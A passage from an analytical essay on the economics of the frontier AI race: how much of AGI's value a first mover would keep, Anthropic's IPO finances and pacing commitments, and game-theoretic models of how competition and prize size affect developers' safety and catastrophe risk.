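Mowshowitz thinks the decisions on Amodei's list were expensive, but suspects that other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. The government could be one of those considerations. The unveiling of Mythos in April led the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for the industry, and the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's most advanced models at some point in 2026. It is unclear whether either affected the June release.

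Costly decisions are also hard to treat as proof of a company's motives. Amodei's theory is that responsible practices attract employees and customers. If he is right, some apparent sacrifices will pay for themselves, as the Pentagon refusal partly did. That makes it more plausible that rivals will copy the practices, but a company interested only in profit might then adopt them too.

### Do calls for pacing protect the leaders?

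Critics suspect that the companies in front want to slow the race because they are winning it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere, but argues that every part of his plan benefits Anthropic and that Anthropic will revise any part that gets in its way. The plan would require other companies to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already uses. Karpf also observes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the sale of shares.

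The example shows why a leader would like a pacing rule. If two firms with even chances race at a 30 percent risk, each expects −57.5. Suppose a rule gives safety researchers time to cut the risk to 9 percent but fixes the order in which the firms finish. The leader would then expect +59 and the follower −27. Both gain from the rule, but the leader gains almost four times as much. So Karpf can be right that pacing helps Anthropic even if it harms no one else.

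One attraction of coordinated pacing, Amodei wrote in September, is that companies could do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". His proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so small newcomers wouldn't bear its costs until they had nearly caught up. A dominant company trying to keep newcomers out would normally prefer rules that were expensive for small firms.

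The details of Anthropic's lobbying give critics better evidence. In the autumn, someone leaked a bill that Anthropic had drafted for Congress. It would have replaced significant parts of state law on AI, and Calvin thought it set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block a dangerous system. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled this better. By November he wanted federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed, and he opposed weakening companies' existing liability for harm. A company trying to push its losses onto other people would have wanted the opposite. However, he changed his position after public criticism, and supporting a principle in an essay is easier than supporting it in a bill.

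Karpf also doubts that evaluators inside a company will remain independent. They depend on Anthropic if it pays them well, and may hope for a much better-paid job there if it doesn't. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to expose fraud at the energy company Enron. Amodei models the scheme on bank supervisors, who are in banks because the government requires it. He agrees that the law should require evaluators, so he and Karpf mostly disagree about how useful a voluntary scheme is in the meantime. An evaluator whom a company can dismiss gives its rivals much less reason to trust its restraint than one whom it can't.

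### Conduct that would separate the explanations

Most of what the companies do fits every account of their motives. A company might build quickly because it is trapped in a race, because other people would bear most of the loss, or because it thinks it is the safest developer. In all three cases, it could also warn of catastrophe and ask for rules that bind everyone. The following table shows what each kind of firm would do in situations that reveal more about its motives, using the 30 percent risk from the example.

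| Conduct | Trapped by rivals | Hopes rivals will follow its restraint | Gains because others bear the loss | Thinks itself the safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds fast while rivals do | Yes | Yes, if they ignore its restraint | Yes | Yes |
| Slows down first, at a real cost to its lead | No | Yes | No | No, if a less careful rival would win |
| Stops once rivals have verifiably stopped | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, unless it thinks it can make the risk small |
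| Accepts liability for all the harm it might cause | Yes, if rivals must too | Yes, if rivals must too | No | Yes, if it trusts its own safety work |
| Lets a slightly safer rival win | No | No | No | Yes, if safety is its main aim |

Anthropic's training delay is the closest any company on record has come to slowing down first. It would be much stronger evidence if the company extended the delay after a rival overtook it. OpenAI's July pause is harder to interpret because an accident forced it. Neither company has stood aside for a rival it judged safer.

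It is also unclear what the companies would do if everyone else stopped, and Amodei's statements suggest different answers. In January he said he would prefer a world in which all the companies slowed down together. In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of AI's benefits and partly because he believes people can build it safely. A company that expected to lose by building AGI, and built it only because of its rivals, would regard a universal stop as infeasible but very desirable. His November position fits better with a company that expects to gain from AGI if everyone moves slowly enough.

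Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. That would depart from Tan's model, in which a firm keeps racing until AGI has almost no chance of being safe. But Amodei gave no level of risk at which the company would stop, and it had already given up its commitment to stop unilaterally. If Anthropic published a threshold in advance and let evaluators it couldn't dismiss decide when a model had crossed it, outsiders could check whether the company kept its word.

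## How much of AGI's value the first company would keep

In the two-firm example, the prize is 100 because the winner gets the whole market and the follower gets nothing. A real winner would have to share the value, because much of the value of a new technology goes to customers through lower prices, and some goes to imitators and suppliers. If the winner keeps only a little of it, companies may be taking a large risk for a small prize.

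### What innovators have usually kept

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that US innovators kept about 2.2 percent of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001, and that consumers got most of the rest.

Nordhaus compared profits with productivity growth in US business outside farming and estimated that innovators initially keep about 7 percent of the savings from their innovations. At that share, a process that cuts the cost of making a product by $10 would lower its price by $9.30 and leave the innovator 70 cents. As rivals copy the process, the price falls further, and Nordhaus judged that the innovator's share shrinks by about 20 percent a year. Customers keep benefiting after the extra profits have disappeared, so the innovator's share of the total benefit is well below 7 percent. At a discount rate of 9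 percent, for example, it is 0.07 × 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.20), or 2.2 percent.

If AGI produced $10 trillion of surplus a year, about 8 percent of the world's current output, AI companies together would keep $220 billion at Nordhaus's share of 2.2 percent. If they kept 20 percent, they would get $2 trillion. The value of being first also depends on how much the second company would get.

| Share kept by AI companies | All AI companies, per year | Prize if the winner takes everything | Prize if the leader gets 50% and the second company 30% |
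|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | $220 billion | $220 billion | $44 billion |
| 20% | $2 trillion | $2 trillion | $400 billion |

The largest prize in the table is about 45 times the smallest, though AGI is equally valuable to society in every case.

Nordhaus's 2.2 percent is an average over the whole life of an innovation, so it doesn't show how much of the profit comes early. With his initial share and rate of decline, AI companies would keep $700 billion in the first year, about $230 billion in the sixth and $75 billion in the eleventh. The 2.2 percent is also an average across the economy, where the inventor of a patented drug can keep far more than 2 percent and many inventors get nothing.

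The $10 trillion is an assumption, but some forecasts would support it. *The AGI Windfall Mirage* (Graylin, 2026) cites a survey by Karger and colleagues that asked economists, AI experts and others about US growth. If AI surpassed people at most tasks by 2030, the median AI expert expected growth of 5.3 percent a year until 2050. After seven years, that would add about $10 trillion a year to US output compared with the usual official forecast of 1.7 percent growth. But respondents considered this scenario less likely than slower ones. The median forecast in every group was about 2.5 percent a year through 2030, which would add about $1.1 trillion after four years, and Nordhaus's share of that would be $24 billion.

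Graylin, a technology executive who now studies the economics of AI, thinks the first company to reach AGI won't get the windfall it hopes for. He plays down the survey's fast scenario by writing that none of the survey's forecasts doubles trend growth, but the forecast of 5.3 percent is about three times the 1.7 percent trend. His argument about who would get the gains is stronger.

### Why pioneers often lose

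David Teece's *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986) explains why some innovators keep so little of the value they create. An innovator's profit depends on how easily rivals can copy its product and on who owns the complementary assets, meaning the factories, sales networks and other things needed to make and sell it. The British company EMI introduced the CT scanner in the early 1970s. General Electric and other rivals made their own scanners and were better at selling complex equipment to hospitals and servicing it. EMI left the business within about a decade.

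AI companies also depend on other firms' assets. Anthropic buys computing power from Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). SpaceX owns xAI, which builds competing models.

In *Pioneer Advantage* (1993), Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis used reports from each period to trace 50 product categories back to their beginnings. They found that 47 percent of pioneers had failed and only 11 percent still led their markets. Pioneers' average market share was 10 percent. Earlier studies of consumer products had reported an average of about 30 percent, but they mostly used data from companies that had survived, and they let companies describe themselves as pioneers.

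Survivorship bias led the earlier researchers to overestimate pioneers' market share. If 47 of 100 pioneers fail and the other 53 each have 19 percent of their market, the average for all 100 is 10 percent, but a researcher who finds only the survivors gets 19 percent. The figure rises further if the researcher mistakes a successful latecomer for the pioneer. Chux disposable diapers, for example, were on sale for decades before Pampers, which many people think of as the first.

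AI markets change much faster than the market for diapers, so we can't infer AGI's market shares from these averages. But a rival has already overtaken one AI pioneer, at least in investors' valuations. OpenAI brought chatbots to a mass audience with ChatGPT in 2022. In November 2026 it was seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, while Anthropic sold shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

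### The case for winner-take-most

AGI could still be an exception. *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), by Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery, describes how a pioneer can stay ahead by building a technological lead, securing scarce assets before its rivals, and making it hard for customers to switch.

The technological lead might matter most, because AI can help to build better AI. If a model's ability, by some measure, doubles every year, a company six months ahead has a model about 1.4 times as good as its rival's. If AI does so much of the research that ability doubles every two months, the same lead makes the company's model eight times as good. Customers might pay a lot more for that model, or the company might use it to do things its rival can't.

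Anthropic expects AI to speed up its progress. It has a threshold for when one year brings as much progress as two years did between 2018 and 2024. At that speed, a six-month lead is worth as much as a full year's lead used to be. Yicai reports that on November 2, Anthropic told investors it might soon reach the threshold, though it hadn't concluded that any existing model had reached it. Eight days later, it said it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models.

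However, faster progress doesn't by itself make the lead last longer. If the follower speeds up in the same way when its own models reach the same level, it stays six months behind. To get permanently out of reach, the winner would have to use its lead to slow the follower down, perhaps by outbidding it for chips and researchers. Self-improvement could also make rival models more alike. If AI systems with similar chips and data all search for the best way to build a model, they may arrive at much the same answer, leaving the companies little to compete on except price.

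Computing power is scarce, so a company that books chips and data centers years ahead can leave its rivals short. Anthropic has committed to spending $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, including $70 billion within 12 months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). But its rivals are also buying. Google announced plans in June to raise $80 billion for its own AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

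Switching costs could also help, especially with business customers that build their operations around one company's models. Tully reports that 11,900 customers now spend more than $100,000 a year with Anthropic, up from 950 in September 2025. But that growth also shows how quickly businesses can take up a new supplier. Individuals seem to switch even more easily. Graylin writes that after OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon early in 2026, some of its paying subscribers moved to Anthropic in protest.

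A company could also avoid competing on the price of its models by keeping the best one for itself. It might use AGI to invent drugs and sell them, since patents protect drugs from imitation far better than anything protects chatbots. In October, Anthropic bought a one-person drug company, according to a Yicai headline that describes AI giants as moving into the industry together. A company with a large enough lead might also gain political or military power, and its market share would then hardly matter. These possibilities are the strongest case for a huge prize, because they don't depend on customers continuing to pay high prices for something that rivals can soon offer.

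### How long a lead would be worth

One reason to doubt that the first company would keep most of AGI's value is that leads are short. The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei has said. Some of their competitors publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that the best of these trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. Graylin argues that Chinese developers can train models for a tenth of what American developers spend and make a profit even when they give the models away.

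A competitor can take much of the leading company's business without matching its best model. Graylin compares frontier models to supercars in a world that mostly needs buses and mopeds. Suppose a person charges $100 for a task, and the leading company has the only AI model that can do it. The company can charge almost $100. Once an open-weight model can do the same task for $2 of computing, customers will pay the company only $2 plus whatever its model's extra quality or convenience is worth to them. The company can keep charging high prices only for tasks that the open-weight model still can't do.

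Even a short monopoly could be worth a lot. If AGI produced $10 trillion of surplus a year and the leader kept 20 percent of it for three months, it would earn $500 billion, enough to pay more than half of Anthropic's commitments. But customers would have to adopt AGI almost at once, and they seem unlikely to, because most might need more than three months to prepare. Graylin, Elisa Pereira and Erik Brynjolfsson studied 51 successful uses of AI in business for Stanford's *The Enterprise AI Playbook*. Some took weeks and others took years, even with the same technology. Less visible tasks, such as reorganizing work and cleaning up data, accounted for 77 percent of the hardest problems.

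The same study suggests that customers own an important complementary asset, in Teece's sense. The median productivity gain was 71 percent in the most successful kind of deployment, where AI agents asked people for help only with difficult cases. Graylin argues that the business using the AI gets that gain at first, and that competition eventually passes it on to consumers. But the study doesn't show how much the AI companies could have charged. A customer with a 71 percent gain might pay much more if it had no other supplier.

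### Prices and what users gain

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen fast. According to Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025*, the cost of using a model about as good as GPT-3.5, the one behind the original ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. Competition was still pushing prices down in 2026. OpenAI halved the price of a new model on the day Anthropic filed its prospectus, according to another Yicai headline. Axios reports that some businesses are reconsidering their AI spending and looking at cheaper models.

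Anthropic has coped well with cheaper rivals so far. Nolan reports that the company estimates that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so the reductions took away about a tenth of the growth it would otherwise have had, which is far from the collapse Graylin predicts. However, the estimate excludes sales Anthropic lost to cheaper rivals.

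Users appear to keep most of the value of generative AI. Avinash Collis and Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much someone would have to pay them to give it up for a month. The average was $98, which for about 82 million users came to roughly $97 billion of consumer surplus in 2024. The main AI companies earned about $7 billion in the United States from such products that year. If both figures are right, companies collected about 7 percent of the total value as revenue, and their profit was smaller still. Such surveys are imprecise, and this one covered only consumers, many of whom use AI for free. Businesses pay far more and may keep a smaller share of the value.

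Falling prices can also make these gains hard to see in economic statistics. Graylin imagines AI letting bakeries make ten times as much bread, so that competition pushes the price of a loaf from $4 to $0.40. Total spending on bread would stay the same if people bought ten times as many loaves, and fall by 80 percent if they bought only twice as many. Customers would be better off in both cases, but the bakers' revenue wouldn't grow.

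### Suppliers and governments

Computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic 57 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, Yicai reports. Sacra's figures imply that the company had 42 cents left from each dollar of revenue after paying these costs in the third quarter, down from 52 cents in the second. This shows how quickly computing costs can reduce the share of revenue a growing company keeps, though these figures aren't margins on serving customers.

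Racing may strengthen the suppliers, because companies that expect an enormous prize bid up the price of chips, electricity and data centers. Graylin points out that each company's spending raises its competitors' costs while the price of what they all sell keeps falling. In the worst case for the companies, the owners of scarce equipment could collect much of AGI's value before any company had built it.

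Suppliers can't count on getting rich either. Graylin's main historical example is Cisco, which sold networking equipment during the internet boom. It became the world's most valuable company in March 2000, worth about $555 billion. Its shares then fell by more than 85 percent and didn't return to their peak until December 2025, even though the internet grew as much as optimists had predicted. But Cisco's revenue kept growing, so the example mainly shows that investors can pay too much for a successful company, not that the company kept little of the value it created.

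Governments could take another part of the value through taxes. Graylin favors a surcharge on each token companies sell, higher taxes on data centers, and a levy on firms that replace many workers with AI. A 50 percent tax on AI profits would halve the first company's profits from AGI, whatever its share of the market. The effect of a token surcharge would be harder to predict, since companies could pass some of it on to customers, and Graylin expects it to push customers toward smaller models.

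A government might also take control of AGI. If a company thought there was a 30 percent chance of this, and expected to recover only its costs if it happened, a prize of 100 would be worth 70 to it. The risk is probably greatest when the prize is largest, because a government would be least willing to leave AGI in private hands if it gave one company power over the economy or the military. But governments could also increase the winner's share. For example, if the United States banned Chinese open-weight models, American companies could charge more at home.

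### From a $30 trillion market to a profit

Before it filed its prospectus, Anthropic was preparing to tell investors that its total addressable market was worth more than $30 trillion a year, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic wants investors to believe its 'total addressable market'*. That is the revenue a company could theoretically earn if it captured the whole market. Anthropic reportedly based its figure on all the work that AI models could do. The figure is close to the annual output of the United States, which is $32.5 trillion.

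SpaceX estimated its market at $28.5 trillion. About 80 percent of that was for "enterprise applications", although the world spends only $5 trillion to $6 trillion a year on all information technology and software, according to Graylin. He concludes that SpaceX is counting the wages of white-collar workers whom AI might replace. He also says that many AI executives and investors privately expect the first company to reach AGI to collect nearly all those wages. A market estimate isn't good evidence for that belief, because a company can describe an enormous market while expecting to win only a small share of it.

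Even a company that won the whole market wouldn't earn $30 trillion in profit. Addressable revenue also differs greatly from producer surplus, which is what sellers have left after variable costs. The assumptions in the following table are invented, except for the margin, which is PitchBook's (2026) estimate of Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin.

| Step | Assumption | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
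| Wages for all the work AI might do | The claimed market | $30 trillion |
| Wages for the work AI takes over | One third | $10 trillion |
| AI companies' revenue | AI costs a tenth of the wages it replaces | $1 trillion |
| Producer surplus | 44% remains after the cost of serving customers | $440 billion |
| The leader's part | Half | $220 billion |
| Prize for being first | The second company gets 30% | $88 billion |

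The businesses that buy the AI save $9 trillion, which they may later pass on to their own customers. AI companies receive 4.4 percent of the original $10 trillion, twice the share Nordhaus found, from which they must still pay for training. Being first is worth only about 0.3 percent of the claimed market.

The surplus depends most on the price. If a lack of competition let AI companies charge half the wages they replaced, their revenue would be $5 trillion. Serving the customers would still cost $560 billion, leaving a surplus of $4.4 trillion, ten times the surplus under competition. The prize is small only if the companies compete, so a company that could end the competition would have a very strong reason to do so.

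### What investors are betting on

Anthropic's actual sales are tiny compared with $30 trillion. Its revenue was $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). Its operating margin, excluding stock-based pay and charitable charges, fell from 19 percent in the second quarter to 15 percent in the third, though Nolan notes that the adjusted profit still rose slightly in dollars.

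Anthropic expects to spend about $447.5 billion of its commitments by the end of 2030, Yicai reports. That is about $105 billion a year, compared with current revenue of $68 billion a year (the third quarter's $17.0 billion times four). Anthropic reportedly hopes for annual sales of nearly $200 billion by the end of the decade. If revenue rose steadily to that level, the commitments would take almost 80 percent of revenue over the period. The company may grow faster, and it may be able to avoid some of the spending, because about $213.8 billion of the total commitments depend on conditions such as a partner's financing or come with a right to cancel before they take effect.

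Investors disagree widely about what Anthropic is worth. The finance professor Aswath Damodaran valued the company just after it filed its prospectus (*The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, 2026). The Chinese financial site 金融界 reported that he expected revenue to approach $1 trillion within ten years and valued the company at $1.48 trillion (*“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收*, 2026). His forecasts for 2036 ranged from $200 billion in the worst case to $1.5 trillion in the best. The research firm New Constructs thought Anthropic might be worth only $144 billion. It calculated that a $2 trillion valuation would require profits twice as large as Nvidia's by 2035 (Dina, *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’*, 2026).

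Damodaran assumed an operating margin of a little over 27 percent, which would give Anthropic about $275 billion of operating profit a year on revenue of $1 trillion. If Anthropic kept only Nordhaus's share of the value its products created, they would have to create $12.5 trillion of value a year for it to earn that profit. If it kept 20 percent, they would have to create $1.4 trillion. Investors who accept Damodaran's forecast must therefore expect Anthropic either to create an extraordinary amount of value or to keep a far larger share of it than most innovators have.

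Small changes in the share of value a company keeps can greatly change what the company is worth. Before Anthropic's prospectus became public, PitchBook calculated that the company's earlier valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 and gross margins of 40 to 50 percent. If the margin fell below 35 percent, the company would be worth 70 to 81 percent less. The required revenue is about twice what Anthropic reportedly hopes to earn by then. Even so, investors paid $83 a share in November, above the company's expected price range, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026).

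Investors could value Anthropic and OpenAI at over $1 trillion each whether they expect the two companies to share the market or one of them to take all of it. If both will earn the same large profits whichever is first, the prize for being first is zero. If one will win everything and nobody knows which, a company with an even chance of winning $3 trillion, and otherwise worth nothing, is worth $1.5 trillion on average, and the prize for being first is the full $3 trillion.

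### Racing for a prize that isn't there

A company decides whether to race based on the prize it expects, which may be much larger than the one it would get. Suppose both firms in the example expect a prize of 100, but competition will leave the winner with only 20. Each must spend 20 on development before it knows who has won. At even odds, each firm thinks joining the race is worth 32.5 more than standing aside before development costs, and 12.5 more after them. With the true prize, joining is worth only 4.5 more before those costs, so each firm loses 15.5 on average by joining.

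This is a losing bet even without counting the damage from a catastrophe, which the firm would suffer either way. Firms race because of how large they believe the prize is, but how much they lose depends on its actual size. The most optimistic company is also likely to spend the most, just as the highest bidder at an auction is often the one that has most overestimated what it is buying.

A firm that discovered the real prize before paying for development would stay out. If it found out only after it had spent the money and could deploy AGI, it would still want to deploy first, because a prize of 20 is well above the 7.1 at which Tan's players want to do so. Long contracts can also keep a firm going after it learns the real prize. Tully counts $630 billion of computing contracts at Anthropic and says the company can't cancel 70 percent of them by value, or $441 billion. If Anthropic later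 decided that AGI would earn much less than it had hoped, it would still owe that money. Unless it could resell the computing power, it might as well use it.

Some investors would back a company in the race even if winning brought little profit, because they care more about longer life or new science than about making more money. They could still consider the company a success if it created enormous value for others and kept very little of it.

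A firm's decision to build also depends on what its competitors believe the prize is worth. Suppose one firm knows that the prize is 20 and is certain to win if it builds. Since a catastrophe would cost it 300, it should build only if it is more than 90 percent sure that its rival will build if it doesn't. If it thought the prize was 100, the threshold would be 28 percent. A realistic view of the prize therefore makes restraint much easier, but only if rivals share it. If the rival has told its investors that AGI is a $30 trillion market, the firm may well be that sure the rival will build, and so build too, even though it knows the prize is small.

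## How a bigger prize changes speed and risk-taking

In the two-firm example, the prize affects only whether a firm deploys AGI. A real company also chooses how fast to work and how much risk to take, and a bigger prize can change both. Economists had worked out the effect on speed long before companies were racing to build AI models.

### Patent races

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modeled identical firms that each invest once in research. A bigger investment gives a firm a better chance of success each year, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. Each firm invests more than would be best for the firms as a group, because some of its added chance of winning is taken from rivals, whose loss it ignores.

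Suppose the prize is 100, firms discount future profits at 10 percent a year, and a firm that invests x succeeds at a rate of √(x/300) a year. Two rivals would each invest 12, and the invention would arrive after 2.5 years on average. If each invested only 5, the average wait would be 3.9 years, but each firm's expected profit would rise from 28 to 31. Doubling the prize to 200 would lead each rival to invest about 24 and cut the average wait from 2.5 years to 1.8.

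Extra rivals also make the invention arrive sooner. With four firms instead of two and a prize of 100, each firm invests 8.5 rather than 12, but total spending rises from 24 to 34 and the average wait falls to 18 months. Loury found that too many firms enter this kind of race because each newcomer ignores what its entry costs the others.

This spending is excessive only if the prize equals the invention's full value. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, notes that research usually brings a higher return to society than to the firm that pays for it. So as long as speed itself does no harm, a race can waste the firms' money and still be too slow for their customers.

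### What an established firm will pay

A company that already sells AI models has profits to protect, which can make it either slower or faster than a newcomer. Gilbert describes Kenneth Arrow's 1962 argument for why it might be slower. A monopolist that earns 60 from its old technology and could earn 100 from a new one gains only 40 by innovating, because the new profits replace the old. A newcomer that could take over the market would gain the full 100.

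Arrow's monopolist faces no threat from a rival, but in 1982 Gilbert and David Newbery considered a monopolist that does. Suppose a patent would add nothing to the monopolist's profit of 60, but would let a newcomer enter the market, after which each firm would earn 20. The newcomer would pay up to 20 for the patent. The monopolist would pay up to 40 to keep its profit from falling to 20, and might then leave the patent unused. It could therefore outspend the newcomer even if it was worse at research.

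Arrow's monopolist compares innovating with keeping its old technology, while Gilbert and Newbery's compares it with losing the market to a rival. An AI company could likewise have little reason to replace its own models quickly if it were alone, but a strong reason once it had a serious competitor.

Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that their result assumes nobody can sell a patent. If firms can trade patents, the more efficient researcher always wins the race. Preemption is also a worse investment when research is uncertain, since the monopolist may pay a lot to beat a rival that would have failed anyway. But Etro, in *Innovation by Leaders*, finds that the established firm has more reason to invest than any outsider if anyone can enter the race and the established firm can commit to its spending in advance.

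According to *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a follower that can't overtake the leader may have no reason to compete, even if the lead is tiny. Firms do compete when they learn about each other's research only after a delay, because a follower might then get ahead before the leader notices. This competition disappears as the delay shrinks to zero.

### Why a laggard may gamble

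A follower that stays in the race may have more reason than the leader to take risks. Suppose the leader is 5 steps ahead with one month to go. Careful work adds 10 steps. A shortcut has a 30 percent chance of adding 20 steps, and otherwise ruins the firm's project. If the leader works carefully, the follower can win only by taking the shortcut, which gives it a 30 percent chance. The leader should work carefully whatever the follower does. It then wins for certain if the follower is also careful, and 70 percent of the time if the follower takes the shortcut. If the leader took the shortcut, it would win only 30 percent of the time either way.

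The follower's choice depends on what second place is worth. If a ruined project earns nothing, the follower takes the risky shortcut only if second place would bring less than about 23 percent of the market. The risk of a shared catastrophe could also deter the follower. With the payoffs of the two-firm example, it would refuse the shortcut if the chance of catastrophe were above 10 percent.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reviews studies of tournaments in which participants took more risk when they were unlikely to win and when the winner took most of the reward. But risk-taking also depends on the details of the contest and the players' earlier wins and losses.

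### The first model of a race on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which AI developers trade safety for speed. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

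A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival. A team with zero enmity doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by 1/µ times the cut, and each extra win is worth se, where s is the team's safety level and e is enmity. With n equal teams, the cut also makes disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain balances the added risk at s = µ/(en), or teams choose full safety if µ/(en) exceeds 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A larger µ increases it because the race then depends more on capability and less on safety cuts.

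The following table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with µ set to 2. At that value, the most capable possible team's advantage over the least capable is twice the most a team can gain by dropping its precautions.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
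| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information makes the race more dangerous in this model. When teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is less careful the closer the second team is. If the leader chooses safety level s and is ahead by Δ, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to s − Δ. That isn't worthwhile if s is at most Δ/e, where e is the enmity between teams, so the leader chooses that level. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.3 gives a 40 percent risk of disaster, and a lead of 0.5 or more gives none.

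If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams need to cut corners on safety. The most capable team still wins, so the danger is greatest when every team happens to be weak. Adding teams makes that less likely, which can outweigh the extra competition when capability matters a lot. With a µ of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five.

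Fudenberg and Koh reached the opposite conclusion about information, because in their model a firm can watch its rival and respond. Armstrong's teams choose their level of safety only once, so they can use knowledge of a rival's position to judge how much they must risk to win, but not to enforce restraint.

### From enmity to the size of the prize

Profits alone can produce enmity, even without ill feeling between firms. For a firm in the running example, a rival's safe win is 100 worse than its own, and a catastrophe is 400 worse (the lost prize plus the damage), so its enmity is 100/400, or 0.25. Enmity rises to 0.5 with a prize of 300 and to 0.75 with a prize of 900.

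The next table shows the results of the same formulas with those values. µ is still 2, all firms know each other's capabilities, and the costs of development and deployment are left out. Expected value is calculated for each firm before it knows its own capability, relative to a world where nobody builds AGI.

| Prize | Risk with two firms | Each firm expects | Risk with five firms | Each firm expects |
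|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12% | +8 | 27% | −65 |
| 300 | 23% | +47 | 45% | −103 |
| 900 | 33% | +204 | 58% | −99 |

A bigger prize makes a two-firm race more dangerous but also more profitable on average. With five firms, every race in the table has a negative expected value, and raising the prize from 100 to 300 makes all five worse off, because the extra risk they take lowers their expected value by more than the bigger prize raises it.

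In this model, a larger catastrophe makes firms more careful because it lowers enmity. It doesn't have this effect on Tan's players, because they can't change how dangerous AGI is. Armstrong and colleagues leave out the option of building nothing, so their model can show how an expected loss arises among firms that are already racing, but not why they entered the race.

Later models dropped other simplifications in Armstrong's model, where only the winner's safety matters and everything happens at once. In Polborn's model, the least careful developer determines the danger for everyone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues added the date when AGI arrives. Other researchers, starting with Han and colleagues in 2020, let developers copy whichever strategies had been most successful.

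### Separating the prize from the neglected harm

Gan tries to measure how much of a race's speed comes from the prize and how much from the safety externality, the danger that falls on others. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs devotes a fixed share of its computing power, which it chooses, to making AI more capable, 5 percent to safety, and the rest to serving customers.

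If there is no catastrophe, every lab keeps a business of equal value, and one lab wins a prize worth three times that business. Arriving early doesn't guarantee the prize, but a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

Labs acting together would accept another month's delay if it cut the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, enough to make up for receiving their profits a month later. A racing lab would need a cut of 8.3 points. Because it counts only a third of the hazard it adds, it needs a cut three times as large, 0.75 points, to make up for the later profits. The other 7.5 points compensate for its lower chance of winning the prize.

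| What the labs respond to | Computing power used for capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The prize, and only a third of the hazard they add | 50% | 75% |
| The prize, and all the hazard they add | 3.1% | 33% |
| No prize for speed, and only a third of the hazard | 0.33% | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

The race takes 18 months, and the common rule lengthens it to 69. The labs still reach AGI under the rule, despite spending almost nothing on capability research, because their computing power keeps doubling every six months. Customers and governments, whose interests the rule leaves out, would probably find that delay unacceptable. If the rule could delay AGI by no more than a year, the lowest chance of catastrophe it could achieve would be 47 percent.

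The prize's share of the gap depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the prize for speed first lowers the probability from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap to the common rule. If the labs first start counting all the hazard they add, the probability falls to 33 percent, and removing the prize then closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The two causes multiply each other because a lab that counts a third of the hazard responds three times as strongly to any gain from speed. Averaging over the two orders, Gan attributes 65 percent of the gap to the prize.

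These percentages rest on assumptions. The 75 percent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then uses the model to calculate how strongly the contest must reward speed to make them do so. At a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the prize's average share falls to 44 percent. Below about 12 percent, no reward for speed makes the assumed race an equilibrium.

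The median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent, below that limit. A full-speed takeoff should be more dangerous than AI development in general, so the surveys don't rule out the higher figures, but they are a good reason to treat the 65 percent figure as an illustration.

The effect of a bigger prize depends less on how one divides responsibility among the causes. With the reward for a head start held fixed, cutting the prize to a third of its size reduces capability research from 50 to 8 percent of computing power, and the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent. Tripling the prize raises capability research to 95 percent, which is all the computing power not reserved for safety, and the chance of catastrophe to 81 percent.

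### Restraint, publication and audits

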